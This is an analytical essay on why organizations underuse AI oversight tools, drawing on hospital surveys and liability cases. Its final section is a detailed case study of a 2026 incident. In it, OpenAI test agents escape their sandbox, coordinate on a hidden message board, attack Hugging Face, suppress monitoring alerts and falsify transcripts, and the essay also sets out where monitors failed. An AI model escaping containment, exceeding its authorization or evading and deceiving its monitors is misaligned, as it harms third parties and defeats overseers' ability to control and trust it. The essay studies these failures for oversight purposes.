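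The hospital and aviation findings are compatible. Pilots and controllers are trained to recognize a wrong altitude or an aircraft on the wrong runway, so they usually know when they have something to report, and whether they report it depends on the consequences of doing so. Hospital staff often don't recognize that they have something to report, so they never decide whether to report it.

### Who reports problems with AI systems

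The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories, so it mainly records failures that journalists heard about. A near miss inside a company rarely becomes news, so readers can't infer from its absence whether staff were afraid to report it.

Outside researchers who find flaws in AI systems also have reason to be cautious, because testing for weaknesses can break the developer's terms of service. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes, borrowed largely from software security. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run programs to receive the reports and promise not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. A shared system would pass each report to other companies whose products might have the same flaw.

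The promise not to sue resembles the FAA's waiver, and the shared system would address the failure that preceded the TWA crash. But the developer would still receive reports about its own product, much as the FAA received reports about violations of its own rules. This may matter more for employees than for outsiders, who are describing someone else's mistake.

AI company staff have at least one advantage over pilots when reporting problems. An engineer who reports that an agent deleted the wrong files is mainly reporting on a machine, although a person gave the agent its permissions. OpenAI's staff reported odd behavior by coding agents through internal channels. Reporting that a manager ignored a test result or released a model too early is riskier.

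Some staff have said publicly that they fear retaliation. In 2024, OpenAI faced criticism for exit agreements under which departing employees could lose equity they had earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. It then dropped those terms. Weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and an independent organization. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

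The letter is good evidence that some employees were afraid, but 13 people can't show how common the fear was or how many reports it prevented. A survey asking staff whether they trusted their company's channels would have a similar limit. The aviation evidence is stronger because it includes the number of reports before and after a change in protection.

California has since made such a change for some employees. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain staff who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on their reports.

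The protection is narrower than a pilot's. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not be covered. A near miss that posed no catastrophic danger may not count either. An employee who suffers retaliation may also have to prove it in court, whereas NASA removes the information that would make retaliation possible. NASA's approach would be difficult to copy inside an AI company because if only five people worked on an experiment, a detailed report would probably reveal its author even without a name.

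### When a company's records become evidence

Organizations also have reason to fear the records that monitoring creates. A monitor produces logs and alerts, and staff write messages about what they mean. If someone later sues, the court can order the company to hand these over, and a regulator can subpoena them. An alert that nobody followed up then helps prove that the company knew about the danger, and that evidence wouldn't exist if the company had never run the monitor.

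OpenAI faced a series of these demands after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve all materials related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena as part of an investigation into what its attorney general called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", as announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

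California sued OpenAI on November 16, drawing on the company's own publications. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also cited an OpenAI research report, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Florida had sued over the safety of ChatGPT in June, and its complaint also quotes OpenAI, using a 2025 statement about GPT-4o's tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

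The main accusation in California's suit gives companies a reason to look for problems, although a cautious lawyer could conclude from these cases that they should look for fewer, or at least write less about them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models without the monitoring needed to protect the public. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment, and that by its own account OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

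These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. Having no alerts from its own monitors did not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit, because the victim noticed the attack.

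A company that considered only legal costs would therefore have to weigh the extra evidence a monitor creates against the incidents it prevents. In the invented figures below, records of missed warnings raise the cost of a lawsuit from $50 million to $80 million.

| Situation | Chance of a serious incident in a year | Chance that it leads to a lawsuit | Cost of the lawsuit | Expected cost a year |
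|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, harm easy to trace | 10% | 100% | $50 million | $5.0 million |
| Monitor, staff act on most alerts | 4% | 100% | $80 million | $3.2 million |
| Monitor, staff ignore most alerts | 8% | 100% | $80 million | $6.4 million |
| No monitor, harm hard to trace | 10% | 50% | $50 million | $2.5 million |

The monitor lowers the company's expected legal costs if it reduces the chance of an incident from 10% to below 6.25%, which it can do only if people respond to the alerts. A company that expects to ignore the alerts therefore has a reason to leave the monitor off. So does a company whose failures outsiders would rarely trace to it, such as a lender whose model wrongly rejects applicants who never learn why. A break-in at another technology company is much easier to trace.

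Records can also help a defendant, so the calculation undervalues monitoring by assuming that they only make a lawsuit more expensive. A company that can produce an alert, the decision that followed and the time it stopped the agent can better answer a charge of negligence than one that doesn't know what its agents were doing.

It is hard to find evidence that fear of liability has led AI companies to leave monitors off. California filed its suit four months after the incident, so the suit can't explain why OpenAI's monitors were not running in July, although the company may already have worried about lawsuits in general. A company that avoids a tool for fear of liability is unlikely to say so in writing. OpenAI's conduct since July doesn't fit the theory well, because the company expanded its monitoring and published more about its failures while several states were investigating it. But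 the incident was public by then, and saying little might have looked worse.

The suits may discourage developers from publishing findings more than from monitoring their models. Bonta could quote OpenAI's findings without a subpoena because the company had published them. Another developer could run the same monitors, find the same faults and keep the results to itself, at least until someone sued. NASA reduces a similar risk for airlines by keeping their names out of its database. Omitting names would help AI developers less, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and readers could often guess which company a report described. Removing the model's name would also make it harder for that model's users to protect themselves.

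## Do organizations lack capacity, or give it to other work?

An organization with nobody to run a monitor may lack the money to hire someone, or it may have assigned its staff to a new product. In both cases its managers can truthfully say they are short of people. More money would help in the first case, but in the second the organization might spend it on more product work.

The best evidence on this question comes from US hospitals, because a national survey records how many of their AI models they test, and researchers can compare the answers with each hospital's size, ownership and finances. Hospitals with more resources test more, but many large hospitals still don't test most of their models for bias.

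### What practitioners say they lack

NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025 for its survey of AI monitoring. One was for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 people from companies, universities and other organizations. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and NIST did the same with passages from 87 papers.

The six categories of monitoring from this work require different skills. Keeping a system's infrastructure running takes engineers, checking compliance takes people who know the rules, and finding out how people use the system takes user researchers. An organization may have plenty of one kind of specialist and none of another.

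Participants cited the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", especially when an AI agent works on a long task or a person has to review its actions. One said that either monitoring must become cheap enough to be practical or companies must be willing to pay more for it. NIST files this remark under resources, but companies' willingness to pay is a matter of priorities. NIST also quotes a prediction by Baker and colleagues that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", using slightly weaker models or spending more to run them, to keep their agents monitorable.

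One participant, discussing the difficulty of hiring and training experts, warned that an organization without enough of them could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Such an organization might not recognize the shortage, because knowing what a monitor should look for takes some expertise.

Fragmented logs can add a lot of engineering work before a monitor can run. Suppose an agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund, and three systems each record one step. Someone then has to match the records to check whether the refund was justified. When many agents are working, communication delays between machines make it impossible to record what all of them are doing at the same instant.

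Participants did not know exactly what to monitor, whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, or how to respond to odd monitoring results. They asked for standards that work across AI providers and for guidance on methods ranging from field studies to incident monitoring. They also wanted high-quality sets of correct answers to check a system's output against, because in live use those answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.

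More money would do little to shorten some delays. One participant described waiting months for new staff to be allowed to start and for permission to run studies, even those exempt from the rules on human subjects.

Many of these remarks may have come from people outside the organizations that run AI systems. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI, though people could choose more than one role. Participants also described weak incentives. One said AI companies lack requirements or other reasons to worry about harm to people, and another said companies need customers willing to pay for monitoring as an extra feature.

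### How product work gets the staff

More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 also report a lack of expertise, so at least 81 studies, about half, must report both problems.

According to the studies, senior managers direct hiring toward products, and companies give core models priority over fairness testing when they assign engineers. Testers have to work within schedules and budgets set by product teams. Participants in two studies, from 2024 and 2025, said they only had time to check systems for bias superficially. Advocates of oversight often met resistance from their leaders when it would cost money or delay a launch.

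Low priority can then make the shortage worse. Practitioners in several studies said that colleagues avoided responsible AI work and chose projects with more resources. Those who stayed often took on tasks outside their jobs, and many burned out. Such a company would have trouble staffing its oversight team even if it created new posts, because its engineers have learned to avoid the work.

Start-ups have more difficulty finding capacity for safety work than large technology companies do. In a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, people in small businesses and start-ups saw the value of checking their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left little room for it. If a start-up has enough money for six months, a one-month delay costs it a month's salaries and also uses up a sixth of the time it has left. Large companies are more likely to have dedicated teams, but people on those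 teams also say that product work comes first.

Most of this evidence comes from people who do oversight work or care about it, and staff in almost any department will say they need more people. Budgets and staff numbers would be better evidence. Still, some companies seem to find resources when they have a new reason to. In two studies from the review, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. If a company can find the staff when customers ask, it probably could have found them before. The 47% of large companies in EY's survey that had bypassed their governance processes to deploy AI faster also already had those processes in place.

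### Which hospitals test their AI

Many hospitals use predictive models to estimate risks, such as a patient deteriorating or returning soon after going home. A model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients. A hospital can check a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what happened to the hospital's own patients. It can test for bias by comparing the model's errors between groups, such as patients of different races.

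Paige Nong and her co-authors published one of the first national studies of how hospitals test predictive models in January 2025, using a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used these models, and of those, 61% tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*).

In the newer 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The table shows what share of those hospitals had tested most or all of their models on data from their own hospital or health system.

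| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| More than 400 beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Nonprofit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |

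Belonging to a system makes a much larger difference than size. One likely reason is that a system can test a model once for all its hospitals, and the survey counts tests on the whole system's data. If a test takes $100,000 of staff time, an independent hospital pays all of it, while each hospital in a system of 20 pays $5,000. Independent hospitals could get the same advantage by sharing a testing service, even if their budgets stayed the same.

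The percentages in the table don't separate the effects of size, ownership and system membership. Many for-profit hospitals belong to large chains, so the policies of a few companies may account for their high figures. But Nong's team also found more testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that had built their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Hospitals that build their own models usually have staff with the skills to test them.

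Small hospitals seem to give AI oversight a smaller share of a smaller budget. The Advisory Board (2025) reports on a survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a market research firm. The median hospital assigned 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget to AI governance and safety, but the median was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. At those rates, a large system with a $10 million budget would spend $680,000, while a small hospital with a $1 million budget would spend $23,000, which is too little to hire even one analyst. The sample is small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

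A lack of resources can't fully explain why hospitals skip bias tests, though. Among hospitals with more than 400 beds, 39% did not test most of their models for bias. Across all hospitals, the share that consistently tested for bias was 14 percentage points lower than the share that tested for accuracy. A hospital that has measured a model's accuracy already has most of the data and skills it needs to compare the model's performance across groups of patients. Some hospitals may have too few patients in a group for a reliable comparison, but others probably don't consider the test important.

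Some hospitals also expanded their use of AI without expanding their testing. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of independent hospitals using predictive AI rose from 31% to 37%, but the share of users that consistently tested for accuracy fell from 44% to 41%. This small fall may be due to chance, or to new users who had not yet had time to test. In hospital systems, consistent testing rose from 66% to 76%.

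*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analyzed the same 2024 survey but included models not connected to health records. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 47% consistently tested them for accuracy and bias and monitored them after introducing them, while 33% did none of these consistently. Of the hospitals that did none consistently, 28% were already using generative AI, which produces text such as draft notes. They had enough capacity to add a new kind of AI, although turning on a supplier's product takes less skill than testing it.

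The share of hospitals using generative AI then rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They had expected about half of hospitals to be using it by 2025. The latest figures on testing are from 2024, so it is unclear whether testing kept pace.

The survey had no question about why hospitals left models untested. Nong's team suggested that hospitals might have found testing too expensive, lacked technical capacity, underestimated the possible harm, had no financial incentive, or believed that testing was not required. Only the first two reasons describe a shortage of resources. A research review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, concludes that most hospitals lack adequate resources for AI governance. It adds that the studies it covers do not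 establish whether limited capacity causes the other gaps in oversight.

### How neglect creates a shortage

An organization can begin with enough staff and create a shortage by neglecting maintenance. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, call this the capability trap. They developed the idea to explain why manufacturers struggled to keep up maintenance and improve their processes. It works as a feedback loop:

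1. Output falls short of a target, and managers press staff to produce more.
2. Staff find the time by cutting back on maintenance, training and improvements.
3. Output rises at once because more hours go into production.
4. Over the following months, equipment breaks down more often and skills fall behind, so each hour of work produces less.
5. Output falls below the target again, and managers increase the pressure.

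In an invented example, a team has 100 hours a week, spends 20 of them on prevention, and produces one unit in each of the other 80. Every quarter, output per hour falls by 0.05 units if the team has halved prevention and by 0.10 units if it has stopped. The manager halves prevention in quarter 1 and ends it in quarter 5.

| Quarter | Hours on prevention | Hours on production | Output per hour | Weekly output |
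|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 0.95 | 85.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 81 |
| 4 | 10 | 90 | 0.85 | 76.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 | 0.70 | 70 |
| 7 | 0 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 |

Both cuts to prevention time seem to work at first. Output rises from 80 to 90 units after the first, and the second brings it back up to 80. By quarter 7, the team spends all its time on production and makes 25% less than it did at the start. Returning to 20 hours of prevention would lower output further before raising it. In quarter 8, output per hour would be 0.50 units, so 80 hours of production would yield 40 units, while 100 hours would yield 50.

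Managers may also draw the wrong lesson from the early gains. In a companion paper, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) argue that managers tend to blame low output on their staff's lack of effort. When output rises under pressure, this seems to confirm their view, so they apply more pressure.

In *The Capability Trap*, other researchers use the theory to explain the fatal collapse of a highway bridge in Minneapolis and problems in American health care. How often this loop occurs in AI oversight is unknown, but it is easy to imagine. A team that spends its days checking false alarms has no time to adjust the monitor that produces them, even though better settings would free most of its time. The team really is short of staff, partly because of an earlier decision about priorities.

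In one way the trap is worse for safety than for production. The manager in the example can see output falling by quarter 4 and might realize why. A manager who stops using a safety tool may see no bad result for years. An organization with a 2% chance of a serious incident each year has a 90% chance of going five years without one. A tool that prevents half of all incidents raises that chance to 95%. In most cases, a manager who dropped the tool would have the same clean record as one who kept it, and would have saved money.

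### When the tool costs the organization more than it saves

An organization with plenty of staff may still have a financial reason to leave a tool off, like the hospital in the earlier example that would pay for only part of the harm. To put this in a formula, let p be the chance of an incident in a year, e the share of the expected loss that the tool prevents, L(own) the loss the organization would bear itself, and C the yearly cost of the tool. The organization gains from using the tool if

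p × e × L(own) > C.

Society as a whole gains if

p × e × L(total) > C,

where L(total) also includes the losses of customers, patients and everyone else.

Suppose an incident has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost the organization $10 million and society as a whole, including the organization, $100 million. A tool that costs $300,000 a year would prevent 50% of the loss. The organization's expected gain from the tool is 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 million = $100,000 a year, so it loses $200,000 a year by using it. Society's expected gain is 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 million = $1 million a year, so society loses a net $700,000 a year if the organization doesn't use the tool.

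With these figures, the organization would break even if it had to bear $30 million of the loss instead of $10 million, or if a subsidy or a cheaper design cut the tool's cost to $100,000. Training staff would help only as far as it lowered the cost of running the tool.

Economists have applied the same reasoning to computer security. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) includes an article on how much private companies underinvest in security when others bear part of the loss.

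The formula also suggests another reason start-ups do less oversight. A company can't lose much more than it owns. If a start-up worth $10 million causes $100 million of harm, it goes bankrupt and other people bear most of the loss. A large company might have to pay for all of it. Start-ups may therefore have weaker incentives as well as fewer people. If a survey finds less oversight at start-ups, we can't separate the two effects from that result.

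A real shortage can raise C. Suppose a small hospital would have to hire two specialists and rebuild its logs to use the tool, at a cost of $1.2 million a year. That is more than the total gain of $1 million, so leaving the tool off would be reasonable even from society's point of view. Sharing the specialists with other hospitals might lower the cost enough to make the tool worth using.

Shortages also affect the least profitable work first. If the organization's own loss were $40 million, the private gain from running the monitor would be $400,000, leaving a surplus of $100,000 after costs. Suppose the same engineers could produce a surplus of $500,000 by improving a product. A company that could hire freely would do both, but one that could not find more engineers would improve the product and truthfully say that it had nobody to run the monitor.

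Few organizations know these numbers well, because incidents are rare and a company that doesn't monitor its systems has little information about how often they go wrong. If it believes the yearly chance of an incident is 0.5% when it is really 2%, it will underestimate the tool's value by three quarters. A monitor may also benefit the company in ways the formula leaves out, such as by finding ordinary faults that annoy customers.

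### How to tell a shortage from low priority

If organizations leave oversight tools unused mainly because they lack capacity, we would expect well-funded organizations to use them more, and organizations that receive free tools and staff to start using them. If the main reason is that oversight is a low priority, extra resources should make little difference unless organizations are required to spend them on oversight.

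The hospital surveys support the prediction about funding, but hospitals with high margins differ from others in many ways. They may have more experienced managers or more to lose from a lawsuit. A stronger comparison would follow the same hospitals as their finances changed. If a hospital's AI budget doubled and it still tested the same few models, lack of money would be a poor explanation for the limited testing.

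Fairness toolkits partly show what happens when tools are free, and few practitioners knew much about them before 2022. Free software still takes time to learn, so this doesn't rule out a shortage of skills. In one of the later studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn the toolkits. Training could have solved the problem, or the employers who supported it could already have cared about fairness.

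An experiment could better distinguish a lack of capacity from low priority. Researchers could take 200 hospitals that use the same predictive model without testing it, and give 100 of them, chosen at random, free testing software and a half-time analyst for two years. If 70 of the supported hospitals tested the model and only 15 of the others did, a lack of capacity would explain most of the non-use. If the numbers were 25 and 15, low priority would be more likely. Researchers could also record how many hospitals tried to move the analyst to other work, and how many kept testing after the support ended.

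Until someone runs such an experiment, organizations that already have the resources are the most useful cases. OpenAI had money, engineers and a working monitor in July 2026, so a general shortage of capacity is unlikely to explain the gap in its coverage. The team running the evaluations could still have been short of time.

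## Why did OpenAI's monitors not run on the evaluations that went wrong?

OpenAI ran its monitors on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include hacking tests inside an isolated environment. Its published rules did not require monitors on those tests either. The company has published little about who decided what to monitor or whether anyone objected.

The missing monitors were only part of the failure. Staff noticed signs of trouble at least three times before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and each time OpenAI let the work continue or soon restarted it.

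### From the first warnings to the break-in

ExploitGym, the evaluation at the center of the incident, tests hacking skill. Each AI agent gets software with a known weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve hidden data. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs such tests to learn how dangerous the model could be and what safeguards it needs. The agents work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended them to have no contact with the internet or with one another.

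In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service that supplied them with software, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer accompanying technical report. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the service as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

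On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

The agents' heavy activity crashed the shared service late on July 4. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 and found that someone had gained administrator access to the service. It took the service offline and fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

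Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a security alert about OpenAI's internal systems led staff to the agents, and the staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On July 20 the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they were investigating the same attack. California's suit alleges that OpenAI learned only from Hugging Face that it had lost control, but OpenAI says its own alert came first.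 Either way, OpenAI found out more than eight days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face.

### What was running and what was not

OpenAI had at least four safeguards that it did not use on these evaluations. Two others were in place.

| Safeguard | Where OpenAI used it before the incident | Did it run on these evaluations? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct | Many frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents | No |
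| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests | Customer products | No |
| Detailed instructions to stay within bounds | Customer products | No, only short general instructions |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent takes them | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No |
| Security monitoring of networks and accounts | Research environment | Yes |
| Sandbox | Training and evaluation | Yes, but agents got out |

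OpenAI's blog post and technical report give slightly different accounts of its chain-of-thought monitoring. The post mentions many frontier training runs and a "significant majority" of internal coding-agent use, while the report describes the effort as focused on coding use "rather than research workloads". Neither gives the share of research that the monitors covered.

OpenAI deliberately left the blocking classifiers off because the test was meant to find the upper limit of the model's hacking skill. A classifier that stops a model from attempting a hacking task would make a skilled model look harmless.

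The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also run tests with safeguards off. It found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. In a July 2026 test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, though the institute said no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's October assessment, the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 therefore already had the internet access that OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox to get.

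OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitors had limited coverage because it concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs. It considered these the highest-risk work because they can combine advanced models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. The need to measure a model's full ability doesn't explain why the chain-of-thought monitors were off, since a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't change the agent's score unless someone stops the run.

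By that standard, a test inside a sandbox would have looked fairly safe, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it worked. We can reasonably infer that staff treated isolation as a substitute for monitoring. If so, a sandbox failure could leave them with neither protection. Suppose agents escape a sandbox in 5% of tests and a monitor misses 20% of escapes. Unseen escapes would then occur in 1% of tests with both in place and in 5% with the sandbox alone.

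This reasoning became much weaker once agents got around the restrictions. Staff saw forbidden internet access in May and an administrator-level compromise in July. OpenAI responded on July 5 and 6 by repairing the shared service, but restarted the tests without turning on the chain-of-thought monitors.

### Would the monitor have prevented the break-in?

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. The timing is plausible, because the agents first took data from Hugging Face about two and a half days after the first message on the new board.

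But this claim is about the system OpenAI had in August. For its review of the incident, the company used what its investigators had learned to make the monitor better at detecting the kinds of behavior involved. A monitor tuned on an incident should do well on that incident, so the claim doesn't show what OpenAI's early July monitor would have caught.

A separate test of auto-review is better evidence about OpenAI's existing tools. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran auto-review on records of agents involved in the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. The company does not describe tuning auto-review on the incident first, but it chose records that it already knew contained an attack, and it gives no false alarm rate.

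False alarms could be a serious problem in a hacking test, because the assigned work looks like an attack. OpenAI reports that its production safeguards would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. Staff couldn't tell from such a flag whether an agent was attacking its assigned target or somebody else's servers. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them would produce hundreds of false alarms. A useful monitor would need information about what each agent was allowed to attack.

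OpenAI also tested whether its product instructions would have changed the agents' behavior. With those instructions and the software it uses in production, the rate at which the model compromised infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The instructions could also make the model try less hard at the test, so a company may have to test a model twice to learn both what it is capable of and how it behaves as a product.

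Reading a model's written reasoning also doesn't always reveal its real motives. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing this, some of it from Anthropic. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

In this incident, the agents mostly wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. The records of their actions were less reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors read, but METR did not set out to check this.

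### The warnings that staff already had

On June 27 the on-call staff knew about the message board, the evaluation and the unusual network activity, but let the test continue. They already had enough information to stop it, although more monitoring would have given them more.

When OpenAI opened the July 5 incident, the leaders in charge of detection and response also did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although an internal team had seen activity on it about six weeks earlier and responders had found it on June 27. Rebuilding the shared service then wiped the board, which removed the most visible sign that agents were working together.

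OpenAI already had a procedure for such cases. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a summary of a May 2026 framework, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan through which automated monitors, employees or users could raise an incident. The first warnings appeared that same month. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether employees used the plan without success or never thought of using it.

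OpenAI says that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it can take several kinds of specialist. This resembles the hospital findings, in which staff left most harm unreported because they did not see it as something to report. A security responder who finds a compromised server knows to fix the vulnerability and restore the service. It is much less clear whether the responder should also ask why a model under test attacked the server.

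OpenAI accepts more blame in its blog post than in its technical report. It says in the post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the report that they "could have".

Given the June decision, the missing monitor was probably not the sole cause of the break-in. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the July version of the monitor had a 90% chance of detecting the agents in time, and staff had a 50% chance of stopping the test once alerted, running the monitor would have had a 45% chance of preventing the attack.

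A chain-of-thought alert might have been more persuasive than the one in June, though. It would have shown staff an agent's own statement that it was attacking another company, which is harder to dismiss than odd network traffic.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out that it was incomplete.

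Their investigation covered how the agents behaved, mostly between July 7 and July 13. It did not cover the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's response or its planned changes. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. The investigation therefore provides no independent check on why the monitors were off, what they would have caught or why staff did not act on the warnings. OpenAI also used CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers.

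METR had to agree to terms that gave OpenAI some control over what METR published. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

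A company can influence an investigator without editing the report, because it decides whether to invite the investigator back. METR acknowledges this pressure. Its staff knew that their report might discourage other developers from admitting outsiders, and they say this affected their judgment while drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

METR's conclusion still differs from OpenAI's in emphasis. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The volume of material also limited METR's review, because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

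A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, criticizes OpenAI's report for including almost no verbatim reasoning by the models and none by OpenAI's employees. The missing employee reasoning matters more for explaining the lack of monitoring. Investigators can read thousands of messages in which agents discuss their plans, but the public has no comparable record of the on-call staff deciding to let the test continue.

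### What OpenAI changed

In August 2026, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It must run during all reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks, and during all evaluations in which the model can use tools. For Astra, the company's next and more capable model, the requirement covers every use with tools. The research model behind the attack was similar in scale to Sol, so the rule would probably have covered it.

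In the new system, simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions in full. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

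Under this rule, when staff are unsure, a test should stop unless somebody can show that the alarm is false. In June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI says it is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page. Its revised incident plan is meant to specify which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can stop or restart the work.

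Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models in September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. The company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". These events show that the August rule did not prevent all misconduct. They may also show that OpenAI had become better at finding misconduct, or more willing to pause training in response.

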